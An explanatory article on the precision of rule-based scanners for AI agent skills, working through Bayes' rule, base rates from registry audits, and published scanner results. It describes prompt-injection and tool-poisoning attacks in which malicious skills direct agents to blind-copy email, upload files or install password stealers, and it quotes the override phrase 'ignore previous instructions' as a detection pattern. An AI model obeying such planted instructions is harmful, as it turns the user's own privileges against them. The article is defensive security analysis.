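# Can rule-based scanners of agent instructions work when malicious ones are rare?

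## What these scanners read and how they match

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and carries them out on a computer. People extend agents with skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for one kind of work, such as filling in PDF forms. Public catalogues called registries list tens of thousands of skills, often without vetting them, and some publishers are attackers.

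Registries and companies scan skills before people install them. The simplest tool, a rule-based scanner, compares a skill's text and code with a list of fixed patterns and raises an alert when it finds a match. Malicious skills make up a small share of what a registry holds, so a scanner that wrongly flags even a few harmless skills in a hundred can produce many more false alerts than true ones. Whether such a scanner is still worth running depends partly on whether people take an alert to mean that the skill is malicious or only that somebody should look at it.

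### What a skill contains

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the open standard for the format, defines a skill as a folder that contains at least a SKILL.md file. The file starts with a short block of metadata, which must include a name and a description. Instructions in ordinary prose follow, and the standard does not restrict their form. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates.

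An agent reads a skill in stages. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes the sequence for Claude, the company's own model. At startup, the agent copies the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user request. When a task seems to fit a description, the agent loads the full SKILL.md into the model's context, which is everything the model is working from at that moment. It opens reference files only when it needs them. Claude can run a bundled script without reading it into context, so a harmful line in the script can take effect before the user or the model has looked at it.

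An agent following a skill's instructions acts with the user's privileges. A coding agent on a laptop runs as one of the user's own programs, so a command from a skill can reach the files, saved passwords and cloud keys that the user can reach. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, a study of two registries, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that installing a skill typically grants all of this access with minimal scrutiny or confirmation. An attacker doesn't need a software flaw if the agent follows the skill's instructions. Of the 632 harmful elements the researchers labelled in 157 confirmed malicious skills, 84% were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in executable code. One email skill instructed the agent to blind-copy messages to an attacker's address without asking the user's permission.

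Scanners can also check the descriptions of tools that agents use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard through which servers offer tools, such as a database query, to a model. Each tool has a name and usually a plain-language description, which the model uses to decide when to call it. Whoever controls the server can plant instructions in the description, an attack known as tool poisoning. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, a study by the foundation behind the OpenClaw agent and researchers at NVIDIA, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues count this among the risks of skills, since skills often direct agents to such tools. Cisco's *Advanced Features*, a guide to its scanner for code editors, covers pattern rules that match against tool descriptions and server configuration. A server may change its list of tools at any time, so a clean scan covers only the descriptions offered when it ran.

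### Scanning a harmless skill

Take an invented skill, river-levels, with which a canoe club fetches gauge readings and writes a morning summary. Four of its lines matter here.

```
SKILL.md
  Install the gauge tool: curl -sSf https://gauges.example/install.sh | sh
  If a station reports twice, ignore the previous reading and keep the later one.
```

scripts/fetch.py
  key = os.environ["GAUGE_API_KEY"]
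  data = requests.get("https://api.gauges.example/levels", headers={"X-Key": key})
```

The scanner opens each file and tests its contents against regular expressions, which are compact descriptions of sets of strings. Liu and colleagues give simplified versions of their fourteen detection patterns, and the one for credential harvesting is essentially `os.(environ|getenv).*(key|secret|token|password|api)`. It matches either of two Python expressions that read settings from the computer's environment, then any run of characters, then one of five words in capital or small letters. The first line of the script matches because the club's programmer followed good practice and read the key from the environment instead of writing it in the code.

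Three more of the patterns match as well:

| Pattern | Text that triggers it | What the line does in river-levels | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential harvesting | A read from the environment, then a word such as "key" or "token" | Fetches the club's own key | Critical |
| External transmission | A web request to any address except the local machine | Downloads the readings | High |
| Remote script execution | `curl`, a pipe sign, then `sh` | Runs the gauge company's installer | Critical |
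| Instruction override | "Ignore" or "disregard", then "previous", "above", "instruction" or "safety" | Settles duplicate readings | High |

Each of these lines has a malicious counterpart. A script that steals keys also reads a key and makes a web request, and the expressions don't test where the key goes or why. The override pattern is meant to catch "ignore previous instructions", the classic wording of prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker instead of its user.

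A rule can demand several things at once. YARA, a rule language common in malware analysis, combines patterns with a condition that must come out true or false, as VirusTotal's *Anatomy of a rule* sets out. A YARA rule for stolen keys might look like this:

```
rule reads_key_and_calls_out {
    strings:
        $env  = /os\.(environ|getenv).*(key|secret|token)/ nocase
        $send = /requests\.(get|post|put).*https?:\/\//
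    condition:
        $env and $send
}
```

The rule ignores a script that only reads a key, but it still fires on river-levels, and similar rules flag real, legitimate skills. In the published scan of *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a library of skills for research agents, 28 of the 34 critical findings came from three rules that look for an environment read and a network request in the same skill. The library's maintainers, who were judging their own work, class a skill that reads its own key and calls its own service as a systematic false positive.

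NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, an open-source skill scanner, turns matches into a verdict by adding 50 points for a critical finding, 25 for a high one, 10 for a medium one and 5 for a low one, with a multiplier of 1.3 for executable scripts. The score is capped at 100. A score up to 20 means "safe", 21 to 50 means "caution", and anything higher means "do not install". With the severities in the table above, river-levels gets 150 points before any multiplier, so it scores 100 and is rated "do not install".

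Now suppose the club deletes the installation command and rewords the sentence about duplicates, leaving only the two matches in the script. With Liu and colleagues' severities those two are worth 75 points, or 97.5 after the multiplier, and the verdict is still "do not install". NVIDIA grades its own versions of the two patterns one step lower, at high and medium. That makes 35 points, or 45.5 after the multiplier, and the verdict drops to "caution" for the very same script. (SkillSpector also has a critical rule for credentials that flow into network requests, which could push the score back up. The sum here leaves it out.)

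Severity can mean two things. Liu and colleagues grade patterns mainly by the damage an attack would do, so "critical" means immediate, high-impact exploitation. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) grade their own detector's rules largely by how common the matched behaviour is in benign software, with "low" for common patterns and "high" for rare ones. Their grades therefore indicate how far to believe an alert, rather than how much it would matter if true. When a scanner scores by damage, a powerful but legitimate skill quickly accumulates points.

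The operator decides where the threshold lies. Cisco's *Skill Scanner*, another open-source tool, can fail a software build when any finding reaches a chosen severity. Cisco's *Features* describes policy files in which users can change a rule's severity, switch it off or limit it to certain file types. Truong-Le and colleagues counted alerts instead. Using practice data, they chose thresholds of one alert for Cisco's scanner and eleven for a large collection of YARA rules. But alert counts can be misleading. On their test skills, the YARA collection produced an average of 106 alerts per benign skill and 60 per malicious one.

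### Other ways to inspect a skill

Some fixed rules check the structure of code rather than its wording, for example by tracing whether a value from the environment ends up in a web request. This still counts as rule-based scanning because it doesn't involve running the skill or having a language model judge it.

In language-model review, a model checks whether a skill's instructions and code fit its stated purpose. A good model could detect that river-levels sends its key to the service that issued it. Liu and colleagues added GPT-5.2 to their first stage because the phrasing of malicious directives in free text varies too much for regular expressions alone, so even the stage they call static analysis is not purely rule-based. Instructions in the text under review can mislead the model, and NVIDIA includes protections against this in SkillSpector's prompt.

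A malware-reputation lookup checks whether security firms have already identified a file or web address as harmful. Koc and colleagues describe VirusTotal as pooling the verdicts of around seventy antivirus engines and reputation services. This works well on a known password-stealing program but offers little protection against a newly written English sentence that directs an agent to copy out the user's mail.

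Sandbox execution means running the skill in an isolated environment and recording what happens. Liu and colleagues planted fake keys in sealed containers and watched for 60 seconds to see whether a skill sent the keys anywhere. A stolen fake key is far better evidence than a pattern match, but a skill that waits for a certain date or machine will pass.

Products combine these methods under one name. According to Cisco's *FAQ*, Skill Scanner runs three analysers by default, none of which needs network access: one for patterns, one for compiled Python files and one for chains of shell commands. Language-model review and VirusTotal are optional. SkillSpector has a static stage and an optional language-model stage, so published results for "SkillSpector" can describe two different configurations. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a collection of labelled skills for testing detectors, reports on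 the static version, while according to Koc and colleagues, the registry ClawHub uses SkillSpector for semantic analysis of instructions and declared capabilities. SkillSpector's rules also change. NVIDIA's project page lists 64 patterns, and its newer *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* lists 68. A figure for either product is evidence about rule-based scanning only if the testers state which parts they switched on.

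### Malicious skills, review-worthy skills and the four outcomes

Whether an alert is correct depends on what the scanner is looking for. A malicious skill is one built to harm its user or take over the agent. Under Liu and colleagues' working definition, a skill is malicious if it shows at least one of six behaviours, including credential theft, manipulation of the agent and hidden functionality, and if its implementation points to deliberate abuse rather than a bug.

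A skill is review-worthy if it raises a concern that a person should inspect, whether or not anyone meant harm. It might store passwords carelessly, request more authority than its task needs, or delete files without warning. Koc and colleagues refer to this wider class when they call SkillSpector's findings "advisory risk signals, not accusations".

River-levels is not malicious, but it arguably deserves review because its installation command runs whatever code the gauge company's server returns that day, and someone reading the skill cannot see that code. An alert on that command is a false alarm for someone looking for attackers, but a justified warning for someone deciding what may run on office laptops.

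With malicious skills as the target, a scan has four possible outcomes. Truong-Le and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner without its language model on 140 skills and treated a single alert as a flag:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 73 true positives | 7 false negatives | 80 |
| Benign | 33 false positives | 27 true negatives | 60 |
| Total | 106 | 34 | 140 |

Recall is the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags, here 73 of 80, or 91%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign skills that it flags, here 33 of 60, or 55%. People often confuse this rate with the share of flags that are wrong, which here is 33 of 106, or 31%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 73 of 106, or 69%. It uses both rows of the table, so it also reflects the researchers' decision to test 80 malicious skills and 60 benign ones.

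Some of the labels may also be wrong. Two thirds of the benign skills in the researchers' full collection came from a public list that they did not check for security, so a few of the 33 false positives could be correct detections. Other datasets use silver labels, such as ClawHub's verdicts, which an automated system assigns and no person confirms. In the table, "benign" also includes honest skills that a careful reviewer would still want to see, so the 69% does not measure how well the scanner finds skills worth reviewing.

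When Truong-Le and colleagues turned on Cisco's language-model review, using a small model, the scanner caught 68 malicious skills and flagged 40 benign ones, both worse results than without the review. They also changed the decision rule from a single alert to the scanner's own safe-or-unsafe verdict, so the model may not account for the whole decline.

Changing only the threshold can greatly change a scanner's results. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Cisco's scanner caught 6.4% of malicious skills and flagged 0.8% of benign ones when only findings of high severity or above counted. Both rates are far below the 91% and 55% in the table, but the skills were different and the threshold was much higher. Counting medium findings too doubled recall to 12.7% and tripled the false-positive rate to 2.5%. For SkillSpector's static rules, counting "caution" verdicts as well as "block" verdicts raised recall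 almost fivefold, from 3.3% to 15.1%, and the false-positive rate about twentyfold, from 0.2% to 4.2%.

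## Working out what an alert is worth

Cisco's scanner had a precision of 69% on the 80 malicious and 60 benign skills that Truong-Le and colleagues tested. No registry has that mix, and the value of an alert to somebody screening a registry depends heavily on what share of its skills are malicious.

### From counts to Bayes' rule

Liu and colleagues confirmed that 0.16% of skills across two registries were malicious. At that rate, a registry of 100,000 skills would hold 160 malicious skills and 99,840 benign ones. A scanner with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would flag 144 malicious skills and 4,992 benign ones. A reviewer who opened all 5,136 would find about one malicious skill in every 36, a precision of 2.8%.

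At the rates Truong-Le and colleagues measured, Cisco's scanner would flag 146 malicious skills and 54,912 benign ones. Its precision would fall from 69% to 0.3% without any change in the scanner.

Write p for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Malicious skills that draw an alert make up a share rp of the registry, and benign skills that draw one make up f(1 − p). Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

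```
precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))
          = 0.00144 / (0.00144 + 0.04992) = 0.028
```

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability that malicious instructions trigger an alert into the probability that instructions that trigger an alert are malicious. The size of the registry cancels out.

The rule is easier to use with odds, which compare the two groups directly. Before any scan, the odds of malice are 160 to 99,840, or 1 to 624. An alert multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, r/f:

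```
odds after the alert = p/(1 − p) × r/f
```

For the scanner with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, the ratio is 18. The odds rise to 18:624, or about 1:35, which is again a probability of 2.8%.

For 50% precision, an alert must raise the odds that a skill is malicious to 1 to 1, so its likelihood ratio must equal the number of benign skills per malicious one. That ratio is about 625 using Liu and colleagues' counts of 157 malicious skills and 98,223 others. A scanner with 90% recall therefore needs a false-positive rate of at most 0.9/625, or 0.144%, which is about one false alarm for every 700 benign skills.

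Unlike precision, the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the share of malicious skills in a test, so it carries over to a registry as long as recall and the false-positive rate are the same there. On Truong-Le and colleagues' skills, the ratio was 1.7 for Cisco's scanner and 1.1 for the YARA collection. The strict settings in *MaliciousSkillBench* had higher ratios, 8 for Cisco's scanner and about 16 for SkillSpector's static rules. But at Liu and colleagues' base rate, a ratio of 16 gives a precision of only about 2.5%.

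Several checks in a row can produce more reliable alerts than one check alone. Liu and colleagues' static stage, which included a language model, narrowed 98,380 skills to 4,287, raising the odds that a skill was malicious from about 1 to 626 to about 1 to 26. Running those candidates in a sandbox left 762, with odds of about 1 to 4, and two researchers then read all of them and confirmed 157 as malicious. These odds somewhat overstate how well the stages worked, because the team counted a skill as malicious only if every stage flagged it, and never learned what the static stage had missed.

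### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Security researchers studied this problem long before skills existed. An intrusion detection system watches a computer or network and raises an alarm at signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) asked how few false alarms such a system must raise to be useful. He begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The fallacy in the title is people's tendency to ignore the base rate, which here is how common the disease is.

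He then imagines a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few UNIX servers and a couple of dozen users. Each day it logs about 1,000,000 audit records and faces one or two attempted intrusions. He estimates that each intrusion affects ten records, based on an earlier study of the traces intrusions leave in system logs. Two intrusions a day therefore account for 20 records in a million, a base rate of 2×10⁻⁵. One security officer, who probably has other duties, responds to the alarms.

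Axelsson treats ten records as one event, so the site produces 100,000 events a day. With perfect recall and one false alarm per 100,000 events, precision is 66%. (The 1999 text has "0.66%", but the same sentence also gives the share as two thirds of all alarms, which matches the formula.) If recall drops to 70%, precision is 58%. At one false alarm per 1,000 events, precision is about 2% even with perfect recall, because the officer gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

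In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson concludes that most people would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. He knew of no experiments on security staff, so he relied on research on the operators of power stations, mills and ships. For security staff, the 50% mark is therefore an educated guess, though a plausible one.

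The 2000 version also compares detectors of the time with the requirement. Axelsson set the target at 70% recall with one false alarm per 100,000 events and plotted results from three published studies against it. Two anomaly detectors, which flag unusual behaviour, had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Two systems that learned from traces of program activity came close to the target. The best signature-based system, which matches known attack patterns, also came close in an evaluation that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran for the US defence research agency DARPA. Several systems missed the false-alarm target by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Axelsson puts their precision at between 0.15 and 0.0015, or very roughly one true alarm in ten to one in a thousand.

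The comparison is rough, and the good result for signatures has the weakest support. Axelsson estimated some points from the published presentations, rescaled the DARPA results from 66,000 events a day to 100,000, and took the best figure wherever a study gave a range. He also suspected that the DARPA background traffic varied too little to cause many false alarms. McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, complains that the evaluators published relatively little about how they had validated their test data.

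Axelsson's view shifted between the two papers. In 1999 he doubted that even detection by fixed policy could reach one false alarm in 100,000 while catching at least half of the intrusions. A year later he called the picture for signatures "less clear" and wrote that proving such systems inadequate would take as much work as proving them adequate. Citing him as having shown that fixed rules cannot work therefore overstates his claim.

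### How low the false-positive rate has to be

Skill scanners have an easier task than Axelsson's detector because a base rate of 0.16% is eighty times his. A false-positive rate of 1 in 700 would therefore be enough, whereas his detector needed 1 in 100,000. The table gives precision for a scanner with 90% recall.

| Base rate | 0.1% false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives | 20% false positives |
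|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 47% | 8.3% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.3% | 73% | 21% | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 95% | 65% | 27% | 8.4% |
| 12% | 99% | 92% | 71% | 38% |

Published counts support base rates near both ends of the table. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed malicious skills in a collection of about 150,000, or just under 0.3%, while an early audit of ClawHub that Koc and colleagues cite found 341 in 2,857, or 12%. The last column is also realistic, since two pattern-matching scanners in *SkillGate* (2026) had false-positive rates of 17.4% and 50.4% on benign skills. A scanner with a 5% false-positive rate is a decent filter at the base rate in the bottom row but close to useless at the one in the top row, so some disagreements about scanners come from different assumptions about the base rate.

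Raising recall from 90% to 100% hardly changes precision. In the registry of 100,000 skills, the scanner would flag all 160 malicious skills and the same 4,992 benign ones, so precision would rise from 2.8% to 3.1%. The odds that a flagged skill is malicious would increase by a factor of only 1.11. Halving the false-positive rate while keeping recall at 90% would double those odds and bring precision to 5.5%, and cutting the rate to 0.5% would bring precision to 22%.

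A collapse in recall, however, sharply reduces precision. The left-hand columns assume that a scanner can have a very low false-positive rate and still catch nine attacks in ten, but the scanners in *MaliciousSkillBench* could not. SkillSpector's static rules had a false-positive rate of 0.2% at the strict setting. At Liu and colleagues' base rate, 90% recall would have given a precision of 42%, but recall was only 3.3%, which gives a precision below 3%.

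Clean results, by contrast, are nearly always right when nearly everything is benign, however poor the detector. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. On skills from sources that *MaliciousSkillBench* held back for a separate test, SkillSpector's static rules caught no malicious skills. If they also caught none in a registry where 0.16% of skills are malicious, a clean verdict would still be correct more than 99.8% of the time, as would a guess that every skill is safe. Users therefore learn very little from a registry that advertises how reliable its "safe" labels are.

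So far, the target has been malicious skills. If the target is instead any skill that deserves review, the base rate is higher and many of the former false positives count as true positives. For illustration, if 15% of skills deserve review and a scanner flags 60% of those and 10% of the rest, precision is 51%, even though the likelihood ratio is only 6.

### Choosing what to count

Axelsson counts ten records per intrusion. If he had divided two intrusions by a million records, the base rate would have been ten times lower. He calls this the unit of analysis problem and admits that he "somewhat skirted the issue".

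Skills have the same problem, because one attack can appear in the data many times. *MaliciousSkillBench* started with 8,414 malicious records, which came down to 7,539 distinct texts and 4,588 families with a similar structure. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), a report from the security company Snyk, gives a total of 76 confirmed malicious skills. That total counts copies republished under a new name or author separately, and the report describes attackers republishing skills this way. Repeated uploads of the same file raise the measured base rate without adding a new attack.

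Benign material repeats as well. Koc and colleagues' snapshot of ClawHub had 187,423 rows of public artefacts but only 67,478 skills in their latest form. A scanner with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 1,870 false alarms if it scanned every row, but about 670 if it scanned only the latest version of each skill.

Counting alerts by larger units also changes the error rates. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) looked at 62,219 skills from the registry skills.sh and found that at least one scanner flagged 19% of them. They then counted a repository (a project folder that holds a developer's code and often several skills) as flagged if it contained any flagged skill, so a repository with seven skills had seven chances to set off a false alarm. By this count, 46% of repositories were flagged, as were 61% of those with widely installed skills.

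The base rate may also be higher for repositories than for skills. One publisher made 85 of Liu and colleagues' 157 malicious skills, so at most 73 publishers made all of them. The full collection of 98,380 skills comes from 11,246 repositories. If each publisher had one repository, up to 0.65% of repositories would be malicious, four times the share of skills. If the false-positive rate more than doubled, as the flag rate did for Holzbauer and colleagues, it would offset some of that gain.

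Users might prefer to count installations rather than skills, since a malicious skill does no harm until someone installs it. If malicious skills were installed a tenth as often as ordinary ones on average, a base rate of 0.16% of skills would mean about 0.016% of installations. An alert during installation would then be far less likely to be correct than the same alert in a registry's review queue.

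The sensible unit is whatever someone will act on. A registry that reviews uploads acts on new versions of a skill, a company deciding what may run on its laptops acts on installations, and a moderator considering a ban acts on publishers. Recall, false-positive rate and base rate must all use the same unit, because combining, for example, a false-positive rate per skill with a base rate per publisher gives a meaningless result.

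### Error rates that do not stay put

The calculation follows from Bayes' rule, which is a theorem, but it relies on the less certain assumption that a scanner's measured error rates will hold on skills it has not scanned before.

That assumption failed badly for SkillFortify, another skill scanner. Its paper, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), reports no false positives on 270 benign skills. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, with the same severity threshold, it flagged 272 of the 455 benign skills from one outside source, or 60%. The other 90 benign skills in that test came from SkillFortify's own benchmark, and it flagged none of them. The likely reason, which SkillFortify's paper acknowledges, is that its benign skills were synthetic and free of malicious behaviour by design, whereas real skills routinely run interpreters and use the network. Across the whole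 test, SkillFortify flagged 25% of the malicious skills and 50% of the benign ones. The likelihood ratio was therefore 0.5, which means an alert lowered the probability that a skill was malicious.

Even at face value, zero false alarms in 270 benign skills is weak evidence that the scanner can stay below the required one in 700. The paper's 95% confidence interval extends to 1.4%, about ten times that limit. A tester would need to scan roughly 2,100 benign skills without a false alarm to rule out a rate above 0.144% with 95% confidence.

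Recall also changes, because it depends on the mix of attacks in circulation. Of the 157 malicious skills in Liu and colleagues' January 2026 snapshot, 85 came from the dominant publisher. Credential harvesting and remote script execution appear together in 83 of those 85, but in only 5 of the other 72. A rule that flagged skills with both would have caught 56% of the malicious skills in the snapshot. After the registries removed that publisher's skills, the same rule would catch 7% of the remaining malicious skills, and the base rate would have fallen by about half.

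(Liu and colleagues give an odds ratio of 556 for this pair, which looks temptingly close to the required 625. But it compares the one publisher with other attackers. It doesn't tell anyone how often honest skills match, and river-levels matches both patterns.)

Each cell in the table gives the result for one assumed set of rates. An operator should expect the actual rates to change as attackers and honest developers change their habits, but none of this makes a noisy scanner useful.

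### Alerts that belong together

The calculation so far treats each alert as a separate piece of evidence, but alerts often have a common cause, even within a single skill. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two matching rules is valid only if the matches are independent among malicious skills and also among benign ones. In river-levels, the key and the web request both appear because the skill calls an online service, so the second match adds little to the first. On Truong-Le and colleagues' test skills, the rule collection OSS-Detect-Backdoor raised more alerts per benign skill than per malicious one (11.7 against 6.3 on average), as did the YARA collection.

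Alerts on different skills can share a cause too, because attackers produce skills in bulk, and this strengthens the case for scanners. The 85 skills from Liu and colleagues' dominant publisher impersonate 85 brands and share 26 lines. *MalSkillBench* (2026) finds that 607 of 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub use a fake prerequisite, extra software that the user or agent is told to install first, and attributes the uniformity to a few large campaigns. A reviewer who confirms one such skill can search for its shared lines and remove the rest in an afternoon. One correct alert may therefore expose dozens of attacks, so a scanner with low recall per skill can still have decent recall per campaign.

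Intrusion detection offers some evidence that grouping alerts saves work. In *A Comprehensive Approach to Intrusion Detection Alert Correlation* (2004), Valeur et al. merged alerts that seemed to belong to the same attack. An early version of their system cut the number of alerts by two orders of magnitude in a DARPA evaluation. They also stress that the reduction depends heavily on the data. Merging turns the alerts from a burst of password guessing into one case but barely reduces the number from a set of unrelated attacks. False alerts can interfere with grouping by linking unrelated events.

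False alarms also form clusters. Al-Mamory and Zhang, in *Intrusion detection alarms reduction using root cause analysis and clustering*, traced alarms to their root causes and found that most of the causes were not attacks. Removing such a cause prevents its alarms from coming back. The maintainers of *Scientific Agent Skills* took a similar step by documenting their systematic false positive. Because false alarms cluster, a large cluster of alerts isn't in itself a sign of a campaign, and may come from a harmless library written in a consistent way.

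By a rough calculation, grouping related alerts into cases would give the reviewer two thirds fewer items to open, and 4% of them would be attacks instead of 2.8%. In Holzbauer and colleagues' data, a flagged repository contained about three flagged skills. If the 4,992 false alarms in the registry of 100,000 skills clustered to the same degree, they would form about 1,600 cases. The 144 true alerts would form 67 cases if a single campaign accounted for the same share of them as in Liu and colleagues' set and every other attack stood alone. Grouping would save labour, but a lower false-positive rate would help far more.

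Clearing cases in groups can also let malicious skills through. Liu and colleagues describe one that copies a legitimate presentation tool, leaving 98.3% of the text unchanged. It adds three lines instructing the agent to run a "backup" script that uploads the user's file to the attacker. A reviewer who groups skills by similarity and clears the original will also clear the copy, unless someone compares the two line by line. Grouping also doesn't help against an attacker who publishes a single skill, such as the one that blind-copied its users' email.

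## Estimating how many agent skills are malicious

Published estimates of the share of malicious skills run from 0.16% to about 17%. If a scanner had 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, 2.8% of its alerts would be correct at the lowest estimate and 79% at the highest. Some of the spread reflects real differences between registries, because attackers upload many malicious skills to some and mostly ignore others. The rest comes from differences in what researchers counted as malicious and how thoroughly they checked it.

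### How Liu and colleagues arrived at 0.16%

The lowest figure is also the best documented. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues crawled 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community registries that index skills from public GitHub repositories without vetting them. They first screened the skills with regular expressions, supplemented by GPT-5.2 reading each SKILL.md file, which left 4,287 candidates (4.4%).

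The researchers then ran every candidate three to five times in their sandbox with its planted fake keys, partly on inputs that GPT-5.2 wrote. Of these, 762 skills sent off the fake keys, contacted undocumented domains, unpacked hidden code or tried to gain administrator rights. Two researchers reviewed the logs and code of all 762 and compared each skill's behavior with its documentation. They called a skill malicious only if both rated malice at least probable, which left 157.

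Of the 157 skills identified as malicious, 136 were among the 73,193 from skillsmp.com (0.19%) and 21 were among the 25,187 from skills.rest (0.08%). The registries' maintainers removed all 157 after the team reported them, so false positives are probably rare. The publisher with the most malicious skills accounts for 85 of them (54.1%). Without those, the base rate across both registries would have been 0.07%.

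The estimate is weakest for the 94,093 skills that the first stage didn't flag. The team drew 150 of them at random to serve as benign examples in a test of the pipeline, but replaced 12 on which the two reviewers disagreed, so the sample can't be used to estimate how many attacks were missed. Even if the team had replaced none and found no malicious skills among the 150, the result would have been compatible with a rate of up to 2%, or about 1,900 skills, which is twelve times the number confirmed.

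### The candidates that did nothing in the sandbox

The 4,130 candidates that Liu and colleagues did not confirm are a larger source of uncertainty. Two researchers reviewed a random 413 of them. They classed 1.9% as attacks that the pipeline missed because they need more than one session, and 4.9% as legitimate security tools. Liu and colleagues say the remaining 93.2% contained dormant triggers, meaning code that runs only under conditions the sandbox did not create, such as a certain date or a production server.

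If the sample is representative, the base rate depends almost entirely on what those triggers are:

| Skills counted as malicious | Number | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed skills only | 157 | 0.16% |
| Also the missed attacks (1.9% of 4,130) | about 235 | 0.24% |
| Also the skills with dormant triggers (93.2% of 4,130) | about 4,084 | 4.2% |

At 4.2%, the scanner with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have a precision of 44%.

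There is good reason to doubt the bottom row. The 4,130 include 605 skills that did something suspicious in the sandbox but that the reviewers did not confirm. Liu and colleagues describe most of these as benign tools, such as credential managers and penetration-testing utilities, and a smaller subset as dormant or incomplete code. A random sample of 413 should contain about 61 of the 605, more than 30 of them benign, yet the researchers report only about 20 benign tools in the whole sample. Chance could barely explain the shortfall, and if it did, nearly all of the 3,525 candidates that did nothing suspicious would have to be malware, even though most of the 605 were harmless.

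The bottom row would also mean that 95% of the first stage's alerts were correct. That stage looks for behavior such as a script reading an API key, which river-levels also does, and the same researchers write that static analysis cannot reliably separate malice from ordinary configuration. They call the 93.2% "dormant malware" in one appendix, but write in another that the unconfirmed candidates include "an unknown number" of dormant threats. A conditional trigger may be just an ordinary `if` statement. For these two registries in January 2026, a rate near 0.2% therefore seems much more believable than 4%, though nobody has published a review of the dormant code that would settle the question.

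### ClawHavoc and the effect of a campaign

The first counts were far higher on ClawHub, where publishers upload skills directly. The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on the registry and reported that 341 (11.9%) were malicious. Koi used an OpenClaw agent for the audit, and a researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated every finding.

Of these, 335 came from what appears to be one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube tools and misspelt versions of ClawHub's own command-line program. Their instructions told users to install a "prerequisite" that was really a program for stealing passwords. Many were near copies of one another with random suffixes in their names, such as auto-updater-161ks and auto-updater-2yq87.

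Without the campaign, 6 malicious skills remain among 2,522, or 0.24%. Three of those six fetch their payload from the same server address as ClawHavoc, so they may belong to it too, which would leave 0.12%. Either way, ClawHub minus one attacker looks much like the registries that Liu and colleagues studied. (Koi doesn't explain how it searched for attacks unlike the campaign, so six is a minimum.)

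On 16 February 2026, Koi raised its count of malicious skills to 824. The registry, ClawHub, had by then grown past 10,700 skills, which gives a rate of 7.7%. That rate is unreliable because Koi had reported the original 341 malicious skills for removal. If ClawHub had already deleted them, the 824 includes skills that the 10,700 does not.

Campaigns can move the base rate this quickly because publishing is easy. According to Snyk (2026), ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account. An attacker with a script can upload hundreds of variants in a few days, enough to make up at least 10% of a registry of under 3,000 skills. Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, cites a higher figure from the security company Bitdefender, which found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed from the platform's first few weeks. The rate can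 fall just as fast when a moderator deletes a campaign's skills.

Snyk's ToxicSkills audit, published on 5 February, covered 3,984 skills and confirmed 76 (1.9%) as malicious. That is about a sixth of the rate Koi found at nearly the same time on largely the same registry. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) explain that the team scanned a saved copy of ClawHub and confirmed flagged skills by hand, and they say that 76 is an undercount. Snyk's detector for suspicious downloads flagged 10.9% of ClawHub skills, or roughly 430, which could have included everything Koi found. Perhaps Snyk's scanner flagged most of ClawHavoc and its reviewers confirmed only part of it. Neither company has published a comparison of the two lists.

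The lowest estimates come from curated collections. The same detectors raised no critical findings in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh. An attacker can't flood a list of fixed length, and a skill needs many users to get onto this one. Still, zero findings in 100 is compatible with a rate of up to 3%, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report malicious skills with substantial download counts, which attackers can inflate. A company that installs only from a short list it has vetted should expect a much lower base rate than in an open registry, but it can't assume its rate matches the one on skills.sh.

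### Newer counts

ClawHub kept growing after February. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 65,175 listings on 22 June, nearly double their March figure.

Around the same time, a security blogger revisited Snyk's audit in flyingpenguin's *ToxicSkills Revisit*, scanning a sample of 1,500 from 68,321 ClawHub skills with regular expressions modelled on Snyk's eight categories. The expressions marked 12.6% as critical, close to Snyk's 13.4%. Lyrik, a code-auditing tool that the blogger promotes, then upheld only 9 of the 188 critical flags. The other flags were for things such as routine installers, scheduled tasks, a skill cleaning up its own folder, and an invisible character used in certain emoji.

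Nine in 1,500 is 0.6%, which isn't comparable with the 13.4% from four months earlier because, as flyingpenguin points out, the scanners, definitions and populations all differ. Lyrik looked for dangerous actions that a skill's description doesn't disclose, which is not the same as malice. It can't detect prompt injection in prose or inspect code that a skill downloads later. Of 37 labels checked, 26 were right. The true share of malicious skills in the sample could be higher or lower than 0.6%.

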